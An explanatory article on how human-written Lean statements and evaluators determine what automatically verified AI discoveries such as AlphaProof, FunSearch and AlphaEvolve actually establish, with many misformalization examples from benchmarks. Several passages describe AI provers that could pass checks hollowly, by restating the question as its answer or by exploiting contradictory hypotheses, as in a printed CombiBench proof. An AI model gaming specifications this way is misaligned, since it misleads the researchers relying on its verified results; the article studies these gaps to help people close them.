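# Human-written formal statements and evaluators in automatically verified machine discovery

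## What an automatic check establishes

In automatically verified machine discovery, an AI system searches for an answer to a problem in mathematics or algorithm design, and a separate, ordinary computer program checks it. The answer may be a proof, a geometric arrangement or a faster algorithm. Researchers accept it because it passed the check, so they don't have to follow the AI's reasoning or find it persuasive. The best-known examples come from Google DeepMind, which announced FunSearch in 2023, AlphaProof in 2024 and AlphaEvolve in 2025.

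Large language models, the text generators that all three systems use, are known to produce plausible but false statements, and automatic checking is a response to this weakness. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) write in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch's checking program guards against such confabulations. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaProof, that formal checking lays the foundation for AI agents whose outputs people can trust even when there is no earlier proof to compare them with.

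An automatic check compares an output with a specification, which is either a mathematical claim in a language that a program can process or a program that assigns scores. In these systems, people supplied the specification. It may differ from the intended claim, which is what the people who posed the problem meant. If a passed check means that nobody has to trust the AI, the question is what they have to trust instead.

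### Proof assistants and Lean

A proof assistant is a program in which a user writes both a statement and a proof, and the program checks the proof. *The internals of Lean* (van Doorn, 2024, slides) distinguishes proof assistants from computer algebra systems, which calculate efficiently and are correct most of the time, and from automated theorem provers, which take only a statement and either find a proof or fail.

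Lean is a proof assistant and also a programming language. A theorem in Lean is a piece of code with two parts. Here is a very small one, which expresses that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold:

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

Everything between the first colon and the `:=` is the formal statement. The proof comes after the `:=` and is a function that takes a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the other order. Lean treats the statement as a type, roughly as other programming languages treat "integer" or "list of names", and a proof is an object of that type. Lean can therefore check a proof mechanically, by checking that the object has the type its author claims.

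In Lean, the kernel does this job. According to the Lean language reference, the kernel is minimal and "does nothing other than check proof terms". A proof term is the complete proof object, as in the second line above. Few people write long proof terms by hand. They use tactics, small programs that build the term step by step and can be arbitrarily complicated. If a bug makes a tactic build a bad term, the kernel rejects the term. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a technical guide, tactics therefore need no trust at all. The same holds for an AI system that proposes tactics, which makes Lean attractive for machine discovery. Users also need not rely on the kernel alone, because *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker, written in Lean itself, which runs 20% to 50% slower than the original and can verify the whole of Mathlib.

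Mathlib is Lean's main shared library of definitions and theorems. A formal statement about prime numbers or continuous functions normally uses Mathlib's definitions, so its meaning depends on them as well as on the line that names the theorem.

### Evaluators

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find a large set, a dense packing or a short procedure rather than a proof. The natural check is an evaluator, a program that runs a candidate solution and returns a score or a verdict. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restrict FunSearch to problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate.

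The main example Romera-Paredes and colleagues use is the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* entries, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists sum to zero in every position when 3 counts as 0. Geometrically, no three lie on a line. Mathematicians know the maximum size of a cap set only up to *n* = 6. At *n* = 8, Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the number of possibilities for a brute-force search at around 3^1,600. Checking one proposed set is trivial by comparison. For any two lists, only one third list would complete a forbidden triple, so to check a set of 512, a program has to go through 130,816 pairs and look up one list for each.

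### What the three systems produced, and what people supplied

AlphaProof produces proofs in Lean. It learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) on about 80 million formal statements that a language model had translated from roughly a million problems in ordinary language. Such translation by an AI system is called autoformalization. Errors in it did little harm during training, because a wrong translation is still a well-formed statement that the system can try to prove or disprove. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students, experts instead translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof proved three of them. Lean's kernel verified the proofs, and a further command confirmed that they relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, then graded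 the solutions under the competition's rules and gave them full points. A sister system solved a geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 of 42 points, which Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) places at the top of the silver-medal range.

FunSearch produces short programs. A language model proposes variations on the best programs so far, an evaluator scores them, and the high scorers go back into the model's prompt. This loop continues for about a million samples. For cap sets, the researchers wrote the evaluator and a skeleton, a fixed piece of code that starts from an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority list that breaks no rule. FunSearch developed the function that assigns the priorities, starting from a constant and ending with a function that yields a cap set of 512 lists in dimension 8, larger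 than any previously known. Only four of 140 runs found a set of this size. That low success rate affects the method's efficiency but not the result, since one valid set proves that a set of that size exists.

AlphaEvolve, the successor, rewrites whole files of code instead of a single function. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, and a scheduling rule that recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, also report a procedure that multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting on Volker Strassen's 1969 method. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* by Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem in ordinary language, a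 starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The paper also describes a newer interface in which an AI assistant drafts all three and the user tests and edits the drafts, so saying that people supplied them can now mean that people approved them.

One problem has been through both an evaluator and a formal proof checker. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve to look for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in spaces whose coordinates are integers modulo a prime *p*. They wanted a construction that works for infinitely many primes. The evaluator could only build each candidate's sets for a number of large primes and average their sizes, so a good score was evidence only about those primes. For a three-dimensional construction, the reasoning system Deep Think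 wrote an ordinary proof of a formula for the size, and AlphaProof turned it into a Lean proof that covers the whole infinite family. In four dimensions the argument was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

### Output, specification and intended claim

All these checks share a form. Write *x* for the output, *S* for the specification and *S\** for the intended claim. Then:

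1. The checker accepts *x*. Provided the checker itself works correctly, *x* meets *S*.
2. If *S* is faithful, meaning that it expresses *S\**, then *x* also meets *S\**.

The checker's run supports only the first line. It provides no evidence about whether *S* is faithful, because *S\** is not among the inputs.

Suppose the treasurer of a club wants to confirm that the members have paid the 4,000 euros the club expects this year. She adds a cell to her spreadsheet that turns green when column C sums to 4,000, and it turns green. But column C lists what the members owe, and column D lists what they have paid. The addition is correct, and repeating it in another spreadsheet program or on a calculator would give the same total. The green cell confirms that the members owe 4,000 euros in total, but not that they have paid it.

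An accepted result is sound if every output that meets *S* also meets *S\**, which is only half of faithfulness. A specification stricter than the intended claim makes the checker reject some good answers, but those it accepts are still sound. A looser specification allows false acceptance, in which the checker accepts an output that does not meet the intended claim.

The definition of a cap set requires that "no three vectors sum to zero". Mathematicians take this to mean three different vectors, because in this arithmetic three copies of any vector sum to zero, so on the literal reading a cap set could have no members. A programmer who coded the literal reading would notice quickly, since the evaluator would reject every candidate except the empty set. The example is harmless, but it shows that the step from *S\** to *S* involves interpretation even when the sentence is short and the people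 who write it know exactly what they mean.

In Lean, the checker is separate from the specification. The same kernel checks every theorem, and only the formal statement changes. An evaluator is both the checker and the specification. People write a new one for each problem, and the same code defines success and tests for it, so an ordinary programming error in that code changes the specification.

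### From the informal problem to the reported result

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) distinguishes five steps at which errors can enter when researchers test theorem-proving systems on benchmarks, which are standard collections of problems.

| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | Does the kernel certify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informal problem | Someone states a problem in ordinary language | The problem is false, ambiguous or ill-posed | No |
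| 2. Formalization | A person or a program translates it into Lean | The translation drops a condition or changes the meaning | No |
| 3. Prover | An AI system searches for a proof | The proposed proof is wrong | No, but step 4 catches the error |
| **4. Kernel** | **The kernel checks the proof against the formal statement** | **Bugs in the software around the kernel let a proof bypass it** | **Yes: the proof establishes the formal statement** |
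| 5. Reported result | Someone counts the passes and publishes a figure | The count includes passes that show no real ability | No |

The AI system works at step 3, where the method does what its advocates promise. The kernel would reject every invalid proof AlphaProof proposed, even if there were a million. But the kernel does not check the first two steps. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that a problem in the ProverBench benchmark gives the general solution of the equation *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* with two variables swapped. Even a perfect translation of that problem into Lean would state a false claim. By their account, most defects enter at step 2, where a translator may leave out a condition or let a variable range over the natural numbers when the problem meant all the integers.

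The same steps fit the other cases with small changes. At the Olympiad, the organisers provided step 1, DeepMind's experts step 2 and the two judges step 5. For FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, step 2 is writing the evaluator and step 4 is running it, which scores one program on the inputs tested.

A better proof checker could not take over step 2, because it checks a proof against a formal statement, while faithfulness depends on whether that statement matches what somebody had in mind. Lean's maintainers acknowledge this dependence in their language reference, where they describe one of their checking procedures as meaningful "if one believes the formal theorem statement corresponds to its intended informal meanings". The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a web page for people who believe they have proved a famous theorem, warns that anyone can give the name `TheRiemannHypothesis` to a complicated-looking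 statement that does not express the hypothesis. The kernel would check a proof of that statement like any other. For several famous conjectures, Mathlib offers statements that its maintainers have compared with the mathematics and judged correct.

A program can help with part of the comparison. When Hubert and colleagues trained their translation model, they had AlphaProof try to prove that a machine-made formal statement was equivalent to a reference statement they already accepted as correct. Where such a proof exists, the kernel can certify that the two statements are equivalent. The check still depends on the reference statement being correct. That statement could be checked against another formal statement, but somebody would still have to read the last one in the chain and compare it with the problem in ordinary language.

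## The formal statements people wrote for AlphaProof

According to Google DeepMind, the experts who translated the 2024 Olympiad problems into Lean worked with the team that built AlphaProof. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems (Problems 1 and 6) and one number theory problem (Problem 2), but did not solve the two combinatorics problems (Problems 3 and 5). Problem 6 was the hardest of the competition, and only five of the 609 contestants solved it. Some solutions took AlphaProof up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

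Gowers and Myers gave the solutions full points, but it is less clear who checked the Lean statements. In its announcement, Google DeepMind says the two mathematicians scored the solutions and credits nine other people as Lean experts. It does not say who checked the statements.

Indirect evidence suggests that the translations were sound. DeepMind published the three Lean proofs and their statements, so anyone who knew Lean could inspect them. Myers had chaired the committee that selected the problems, and before the competition he had written his own Lean statements of every shortlisted problem outside geometry. Within two weeks of the announcement, he had submitted versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6 to Mathlib, with proofs that follow human solutions. Eric Wieser of DeepMind wrote on the Lean community's chat server that he believed Myers had done this without looking at DeepMind's files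 (Wieser (2024), in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*). A serious error is unlikely when two separate translations both lead to the expected answers, but only a careful reading or a proof that the two versions are equivalent would rule it out.

Lean users who opened the files mostly commented on the proofs. Floris van Doorn noticed that the proof of Problem 2 begins with a pointless induction on the number 12. This is harmless because the kernel checks the proof, however strange it looks. But one wrong character in the formal statement can change the question, and the kernel would not detect the change.

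### Problem 1 in Lean

Problem 1 asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive integer *n*, the sum

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋

is a multiple of *n*. The brackets stand for the floor, the greatest integer that is not larger than the number inside, so ⌊2.9⌋ = 2 and ⌊−π⌋ = −4. The answer is the even integers.

It is easy to see that even integers work. If α = 2*k*, the sum is 2*k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1), which is a multiple of *n*. Any other real number is an even integer plus some β that is not 0 and satisfies −1 < β ≤ 1. The even part always contributes a multiple of *n*, so only the floors of β, 2β, 3β and so on matter, and every β fails for some *n*:

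- If β = 1, take *n* = 2. The sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd.
- If 0 < β < 1, the floors are 0 until the first *m* for which *m*β reaches 1, and there the floor is 1. The sum up to *m* is 1, and *m* is at least 2.
- If −1 < β < 0, the floors are −1 until the first *m* for which *m*β drops below −1, and there the floor is −2. The sum up to *m* is −(*m* + 1), which is not a multiple of *m*, because *m* is again at least 2.

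Van Doorn asked whether AlphaProof had received a Lean statement of roughly the following form, with a blank in place of the answer, and Wieser confirmed it. With the answer filled in, it looks like this:

```
theorem imo_2024_p1 :
    {α : ℝ | ∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n → (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
      = {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k} := by
  sorry
```

The parts have these meanings:

- `{α : ℝ | … }` is the set of all real numbers α that meet the condition after the bar.
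- `∀ n : ℕ, 0 < n →` means "for every natural number *n* greater than 0". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the translator has to add the condition in order to express "positive".
- `(n : ℤ) ∣` means "*n* divides". The `ℤ` makes Lean treat *n* as an integer, because the sum that follows can be negative.
- `∑ i ∈ Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋` is the sum of ⌊*i*α⌋ as *i* runs from 1 to *n*, with both ends included.
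- The set after the equals sign is the answer, the real numbers that equal some even integer *k*.
- `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

Omitting `0 < n` would do no harm here, because for *n* = 0 the sum has no terms and equals 0, and in Lean 0 divides 0. The choice of floor matters more. The statement above uses a floor that returns an integer, as does Mathlib's version of the condition in the Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q1*. But Mathlib also has a floor whose symbol, `⌊i * α⌋₊`, differs only by a small plus sign. It returns a natural number, so it sends every negative number to 0.

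Suppose a translator types the plus sign by mistake. For any negative α, every term of the sum is now 0, so the total is 0, which is divisible by every *n*. All negative real numbers therefore qualify, and the expected answer, the even integers, is now wrong. The correct answer to the altered question is the negative real numbers together with 0, 2, 4 and so on. If AlphaProof had found and proved that answer, the kernel would have been right to accept the proof. Gowers and Myers knew what the answer should be, so they would have noticed the mistake immediately and given the proof no credit as a solution to Problem 1.

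If the translator had replaced `ℝ` with `ℤ`, so that α ranged only over the integers, the error would have been harder to notice. The answer would still have been the even integers, so a grader who looked only at the answer would have seen nothing wrong. But the change would have removed almost all of the difficulty, and AlphaProof would have received seven points for a two-line exercise. For an integer α, the case *n* = 2 requires α + 2α = 3α to be even, which forces α to be even.

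The formal statement of Problem 1 fits on one line of Lean, but Problem 5 needs a longer one. In Problem 5, a snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns, from the first row to the last. There are 2,022 hidden monsters, one in each row except the first and last, and no two share a column. Whenever the snail meets a monster, it starts again from the first row. The goal is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees the snail gets across, which is three. A translator has to define a strategy so that each move may depend only on the monsters the snail has already met. If moves could depend on where all the monsters are, the snail could walk down the one column without a monster, and the answer would be one.

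Myers warned in Wieser's thread that it would be easy to get this statement wrong without also writing a formal solution. He later wrote a solution, which was the longest to an Olympiad problem in Mathlib's archive at that time, and found no mistake in the statement he had posted. In September 2024, Wieser said that DeepMind had not released its own statements of Problems 3 and 5. AlphaProof proved neither, so an error in those statements could not have led to a false success, but it could have kept AlphaProof from solving a problem it was otherwise able to solve.

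### Answers that only repeat the question

In four of the five problems outside geometry, contestants had to find an answer and prove it correct. A translator can make such a problem easier by writing the answer into the statement, which leaves the solver only the proof. On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Heather Macbeth asked whether DeepMind had done this. It had not. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician and Lean user, replied in Wieser's thread that if it had, he "would have been ripping the claim to shreds".

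But a blank can be filled with an answer that is formally correct and conveys nothing. In AaronHu's thread *The set of all even numbers* (2024), Mario Carneiro asked what would stop an AI from filling the blank with a copy of the left-hand side. The theorem would then be that the set of all α with the property equals itself, which Lean accepts with the one-word proof `rfl`, short for reflexivity.

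In *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, Myers uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. His mock competition problem asks for which exponents *n* there are positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. The expected answer is {1, 2}, and proving it took mathematicians more than three centuries. A solver who copies the question into the answer can again finish with `rfl`. Myers therefore requires a person to judge whether each answer is a real answer or a restatement of the problem.

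For some problems, a program could do this job. The answer to Problem 2 is the single pair (1, 1), and an examiner could insist on exactly that form. Myers considers Problem 1 a good example of a problem where this is difficult, because there are several reasonable ways to describe the even integers, and no simple rule separates them from every answer that just restates the question. Jason Rute, a researcher in AI theorem proving, suggested in the same discussion that a language model could judge whether an answer is specific enough. That would probably work most of the time, but accepting a result would then depend on an AI system's judgement, which the formal proof was supposed to make unnecessary.

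When Carneiro raised the issue, Wieser asked what prevents a human contestant from doing the same thing. At the Olympiad, the graders prevent it. Their decision was easy in this case because AlphaProof's answer to Problem 1 was the set in the Lean statement above, which is easily recognisable as the even integers.

The DeepMind team also adjusted how Lean processed the blank so that the answer had to be a set of real numbers. Wieser explained that if the system could insert any text, it could write `Int`, Lean's name for the type of integers. Lean would then interpret the equation as a claim that two types are equal, which it can neither prove nor disprove.

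The answers came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could run Python code, rather than from AlphaProof's own proof search. The team gave Gemini some hand-written examples to imitate and asked it for hundreds of candidate answers, according to a passage from the paper by Hubert and colleagues quoted in Wieser's thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025). The correct answer was among the candidates for all four problems, including Problem 5, which AlphaProof then failed to prove. A participant in the thread reports Gowers's explanation that simple counterexamples eliminated many of the wrong candidates. "All integers", for instance, fails for Problem 1 at α = 1 and *n* = 2.

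### Why training can tolerate wrong statements

Experts wrote the contest statements by hand, but no team could have read all of the roughly 80 million machine-made statements that AlphaProof trained on. David Silver of DeepMind said in a talk, which Rute summarises in Wieser's thread, that the team translated each problem in many ways and did not mind whether a translation was true or false.

The altered version of Problem 1 shows why. Suppose a language model had produced the statement with the natural-number floor and the even integers as the answer. The statement would be a mistranslation and also false, but AlphaProof could disprove it by choosing α = −1, and the kernel could confirm the disproof. AlphaProof would then get a reward for correct reasoning about floors and divisibility, which may help with the next problem. The reward depends only on whether the proof or disproof fits the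 formal statement, not on the original English.

This tolerance has a limit. If most translations were trivial or contained the same error, AlphaProof would practise on a poor sample of mathematics and presumably learn less. DeepMind would notice this because the system would do badly on the contest problems. But an error in a contest statement can make the system look better than it is, as in the version of Problem 1 restricted to integers.

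For the hardest contest problems, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof generate millions of related variants and learn from its attempts to solve them. Proving a variant earned no points at the Olympiad, but the practice was meant to prepare AlphaProof to prove the original statement, which a person had written. If that statement had been wrong, AlphaProof would have been practicing for the wrong problem.

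### Myers's case for common statements

In 2024, the translators worked for the company whose system was being tested. Nothing suggests that they worded the statements to favour AlphaProof, but outsiders had no publicly agreed standard to judge their work against. Myers began to draft one, and in January 2025 he published conventions for writing Olympiad problems in Lean. In the announcement (Myers (2025), in *Suggested formalization conventions*), he proposed that all AI entrants in a given year should use the same Lean statements of the problems.

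During the 2025 Olympiad, Myers posted his own Lean versions of that year's problems. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) wrote that if more than one AI system reported results in Lean and they did not share a common version, they had "earned criticism for evading comparability of their results". Entrants could choose a common version other than his, as long as it followed conventions that the Lean community had agreed in public beforehand. He exempted systems that read problems in English and use Lean only internally, but thought that a scientific paper on such a system should also test its Lean component on neutral statements.

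One of his reasons is that students who take the exam in the same language all get the same wording. If every AI team writes its own Lean version, a difference in scores may come from the translations. Even faithful translations can differ in difficulty. When Myers posted his 2025 statements, another participant in the thread wondered whether that year's Problem 1 would be easier to solve if it were stated in terms of natural numbers instead of points in the plane.

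Myers argues that the conventions also need to be public well before the contest. Teams can then write practice problems in the same style, and no team gains an advantage because the final statements happen to resemble its training data.

Myers also wants a formal statement to cover everything the human contestants had to determine or prove, without revealing the answer. Where a problem says "if and only if", the solver must prove both directions, which some benchmarks do not require. He wants statements to exclude artificial values, such as the 0 that the natural-number floor returns for negative inputs. These requirements were not standard practice. In July 2025, a newcomer to Myers's thread pointed out that the usual tests for leading open-source provers included the answer in the theorem. On PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, the ranking for systems that had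 to find the answer themselves was still empty.

Myers criticises how DeepMind handled definitions. Problem 6 introduces the word "aquaesulian" for functions with a certain property. The natural approach in Lean is to define the word once and then use it in the theorem. For AlphaProof, the team instead wrote a single theorem and turned each definition into an assumption, roughly "let Aquaesulian be any property that holds for exactly these functions". Both versions express the same mathematics, so faithfulness is not at issue. Myers argues that a useful prover should be able to work with definitions, since ordinary Lean files are full of them. Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, a later collection of Olympiad statements, states a preference for the single-theorem style for now because it is closest to miniF2F, an older benchmark.

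Even the English text can be uncertain. Google's maintainers took many of their English versions from online copies of the problems and found that these copies often contradicted each other. Myers tries to translate from the papers that contestants received. Many of the official archive's copies from before 2006 are retyped and sometimes paraphrased, so he asks people to send him scans of older papers.

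His call does not seem to have settled the matter in 2025. In Myers's thread, Rute doubted that the one team that had publicly announced an entry would use Myers's versions. The start-up Harmonic later published Lean proofs for five of the six problems and ByteDance solved four, but the questions had to be written to suit the models' language limitations, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*.

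Myers does not think that every use of Lean needs such uniformity. He writes in his conventions that a research assistant for mathematicians should cope with statements in many styles, because its users will not follow a fixed set of rules. A common version can also contain a mistake, in which case the scores are comparable but every entrant has answered the same wrong question. Myers considers that risk high whenever nobody has written a formal solution based on a human one, and he includes his own work in this warning. When he released his Lean statements of the remaining problems from the 2024 shortlist (Myers (2025), in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments*), he noted that he had not carefully checked them.

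## How a formal statement can say the wrong thing

Myers had good reason to warn readers about statements he had not checked. Four teams have examined published collections of formal statements since 2024, and all found errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about one such collection, calls such an error a misformalization, meaning a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical statement.

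The effect of a misformalization depends on how the formal statement differs from the intended claim.

| Kind | How it differs from the intended claim | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Too weak | It covers only part of the intended claim | False success: a proof leaves the rest of the problem open |
| Vacuous | Its hypotheses contradict each other | False success: a proof is easy and shows nothing |
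| False as written | It has counterexamples that the intended claim rules out | False failure: no proof exists |
| Different | It concerns something other than what the problem asked | Either |

A question from the AMC, an American school competition, shows how a statement can be too weak. Three non-negative whole numbers *A*, *M* and *C* add up to 12, and contestants have to find the largest possible value of *AMC* + *AM* + *MC* + *AC*. The answer is 112, reached when all three numbers are 4. In miniF2F, a set of 488 mostly competition problems that researchers have long used to test provers, the Lean version claims only that the value is at most 112. Proving this doesn't require showing that the value can equal 112, and the statement would still be true with 1,000 in place of 112. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, rewrote it so that the solver has to identify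 the greatest possible value.

CombiBench, a benchmark of 100 combinatorics problems, once contained a statement that was false as written. The original problem asks for a proof that if the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in a plane is coloured red, there are at least 1,991 red points. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the first Lean version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are the same point, there is only one red point, so no prover could have proved the statement.

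In a benchmark, the prover loses a point on a false statement like this. On an open problem, such a statement can also lead to a false success, because the system may look for disproofs as well as proofs. If nobody read the statement, a trivial counterexample such as 997 identical points could be mistaken for a refutation of the conjecture.

The miniF2F version of Problem 6 from the 1981 Olympiad differs from the original. In the original, a function *f* is defined by three rules, and the solver must find *f*(4, 1981). In the miniF2F version, the solver must instead prove the rule that leads from *f*(4, *y*) to *f*(4, *y* + 1). Proving this rule is a large part of solving the original problem, but the solver would still have to find the value of *f*(4, 1981).

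Leaving something out of a statement can make it easier or harder to prove, depending on what the translator leaves out. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that missing hypotheses leave a statement weaker than intended, but removing a hypothesis makes a theorem logically stronger, because the theorem then has to cover more cases. The stronger theorem may be false, as with the 997 points. If it is true, a proof of it also proves the intended claim.

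Leaving out part of the conclusion, or a condition on something the solver has to find, makes a statement weaker. One textbook exercise asks for a proof that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow *p*-subgroup for some prime *p* that divides 312. In the Lean version that Ammanamanchi and colleagues discuss, *p* can be any natural number. A solver can choose *p* = 1, for which the subgroup contains only the identity element. That subgroup is normal in every group, so the same proof works for groups of any size.

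### Subtraction, division and square roots in Lean

In ordinary mathematics, 2/0 has no value, and a mathematician who writes 1/*x* assumes that *x* is not 0. A function in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type, so Lean and Mathlib assign conventional values to expressions that would otherwise be undefined. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0. In the real numbers, 2/0 = 0 and √−1 = 0. Any of these conventions can change the meaning of a statement unless the translator adds the conditions that a mathematician would have assumed.

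**Subtraction.** FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, includes a question about two sets. *M* contains the numbers *a*² + 1, and *N* contains the numbers *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. So *M* is {2, 5, 10, 17, …} and *N* is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, and the answer is that *M* is a proper subset of *N*. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout, so Lean evaluates *b*² − 4*b* as 0 when *b* is 1, 2 or 3, although it should be negative. All the values of *b* from 1 to 4 now give 5, and *N* shrinks to {5, 10, 17, …}. This makes *N* a proper subset of *M*, so the expected answer is false.

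Division of natural numbers causes similar trouble because Lean rounds the result down. In another problem, the goal is to find the smallest whole number *n* with 1/2 < *n*/9. The answer is 5, but in the natural numbers it becomes 9, because 1/2 is 0 and *n*/9 is also 0 until *n* reaches 9.

**Division by zero.** Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of the inequality

(*a*₁*b*₁ + … + *aₙbₙ*)² ≤ (1·*a*₁² + … + *n*·*aₙ*²) · (*b*₁²/1 + … + *bₙ*²/*n*).

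The translator used a standard Lean type whose elements start at 0, so the multipliers and denominators run from 0 to *n* − 1. When *n* = 1 and both numbers are 1, the left side is 1. On the right, the first factor is 0 · 1 = 0 and the second is 1/0, which is also 0 in Lean, so the inequality becomes 1 ≤ 0. Lean gave no error for the division by zero, so the translator had no sign that the numbering was off by one.

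**Square roots.** Problem 2 of the 1960 Olympiad asks for which real numbers *x* the inequality

4*x*² / (1 − √(2*x* + 1))² < 2*x* + 9

holds. The answer is −1/2 ≤ *x* < 45/8, except *x* = 0. If *x* = −1, the left side contains √−1 and has no real value on paper. In Lean, the root is 0, the left side is 4 and the right side is 7, so −1 counts as a solution. The number 0 also counts, because 0/0 is 0 and therefore less than 9. Ospanov and colleagues prevent this by assuming explicitly that 2*x* + 1 is not negative and that the denominator is not 0. When they gave the original wording to Herald, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean, it left out both assumptions and also got the upper bound wrong.

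Another miniF2F problem has a false formal statement because of how Mathlib defines fractional powers of negative numbers. The problem assumes that ∛*r* + 1/∛*r* = 3 and asks for a proof that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. The translator wrote the cube root as *r* to the power 1/3. For a negative number, Mathlib defines this power as the real part of a complex cube root, so −8 to the power 1/3 is 1, not −2. The equation therefore has extra solutions, including one near *r* = −143.6. For any negative *r*, the sum *r*³ + 1/*r*³ is negative, so it can't equal 5778. Ospanov and colleagues proved in Lean that the original formal statement has a counterexample.

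All these examples are false as written, but the conventions can also produce false successes. In Lean, one can easily prove that 1/*x* = 0 for some real number *x*, which is false in ordinary mathematics. If a problem asks for an object that satisfies an equation containing a fraction, a prover may be able to satisfy it just by making the denominator 0.

### A theorem about words that do not exist

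The number 0 also spoiled a CombiBench problem from the Olympiad's 2011 shortlist, this time by making it vacuous. The problem is about an infinite word in the letters *a* and *b* that repeats at regular intervals. The word …*abababab*…, for example, is unchanged when shifted by 2, 4 or 6 letters, and its minimal period is 2. In the problem, the word has a minimal period *N* greater than 2ⁿ, where *n* is a positive integer. A finite word *U* is called ubiquitous if *Ua*, *Ub*, *aU* and *bU* all appear in the infinite word, and the task is to prove that there are at least *n* ubiquitous words.

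An early version of CombiBench expressed "*N* is the minimal period of *W*" with two hypotheses:

```
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
```

The first means that a shift by *N* letters leaves *W* unchanged. The second means that no smaller shift does. It looks like a straightforward translation of "minimal", but *N'* is a natural number and can therefore be 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show how a contradiction follows:

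1. Since *n* is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2. *N* is larger than 2ⁿ, so *N* is at least 3, and 0 is smaller than *N*.
2. By the second hypothesis with *N'* = 0, a shift by 0 letters changes *W*.
3. A shift by 0 letters changes nothing, because *W*(*z* + 0) = *W*(*z*) for every position *z*.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction.

They print a proof by an AI model that takes this route and uses no facts about ubiquitous words. The same steps would prove that there are at least a million such words, or that there are none. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because no word satisfies both hypotheses, so the theorem is true of every word that does. Requiring 0 < *N'* in the second hypothesis fixes the statement, and the problem has since been corrected in CombiBench.

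Contradictions can also come from ordinary mathematical shorthand. One problem lists numbers *a*₁ < *a*₂ < … < *aₙ* and adds *aₙ*₊₁ = *a*₁ so that its formula can wrap around from the last number to the first. The Lean version requires all *n* + 1 numbers to be strictly increasing and also requires the last to equal the first. Readers of the English version understand that the increase stops at *aₙ*, but the translator needed to state this explicitly in Lean.

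### Where the errors come from

The effect of a misformalization does not reveal who made the mistake. *Formal Conjectures* distinguishes three levels, according to how much of the error comes from the person who wrote the Lean statement:

- **Translation:** the ordinary-language statement is accurate and explicit, and the translator gets it wrong.
- **Underspecified:** the ordinary-language statement is accurate but leaves out details that experts in the field would supply.
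- **Source:** the ordinary-language text is itself not what its author intended.

The paper describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, most of them from number theory and combinatorics. It contains 1,642 open research problems, as well as solved problems and simpler statements that test the definitions. By the paper's count, contributors have repaired 291 misformalizations:

| Level | Type of error | Repairs |
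|---|---|---|
| Translation | Misrepresentation, such as a wrong quantifier or a hypothesis missing from the Lean version | 140 |
| Translation | Semantic: the translator overlooks how Lean represents numbers or other objects | 103 |
| Translation | Syntactic: Lean groups the symbols differently than the translator expected | 9 |
| Underspecified | Implicit convention in the source | 23 |
| Source | Reporting: the problem changed as people repeated it | 15 |
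| Source | Mathematical error in the source | 1 |

A misplaced parenthesis caused one of the syntactic errors. An open problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős is whether, for a certain function *f* on the whole numbers, the limit superior of *f*(*n*)/*n* is infinite, which roughly means that the ratio exceeds every bound infinitely often. The Lean version had the "= ∞" inside the parentheses, which changed the question to whether *f*(*n*)/*n* equals infinity for infinitely many *n*. The formal version was trivial because a ratio of two whole numbers is never infinite.

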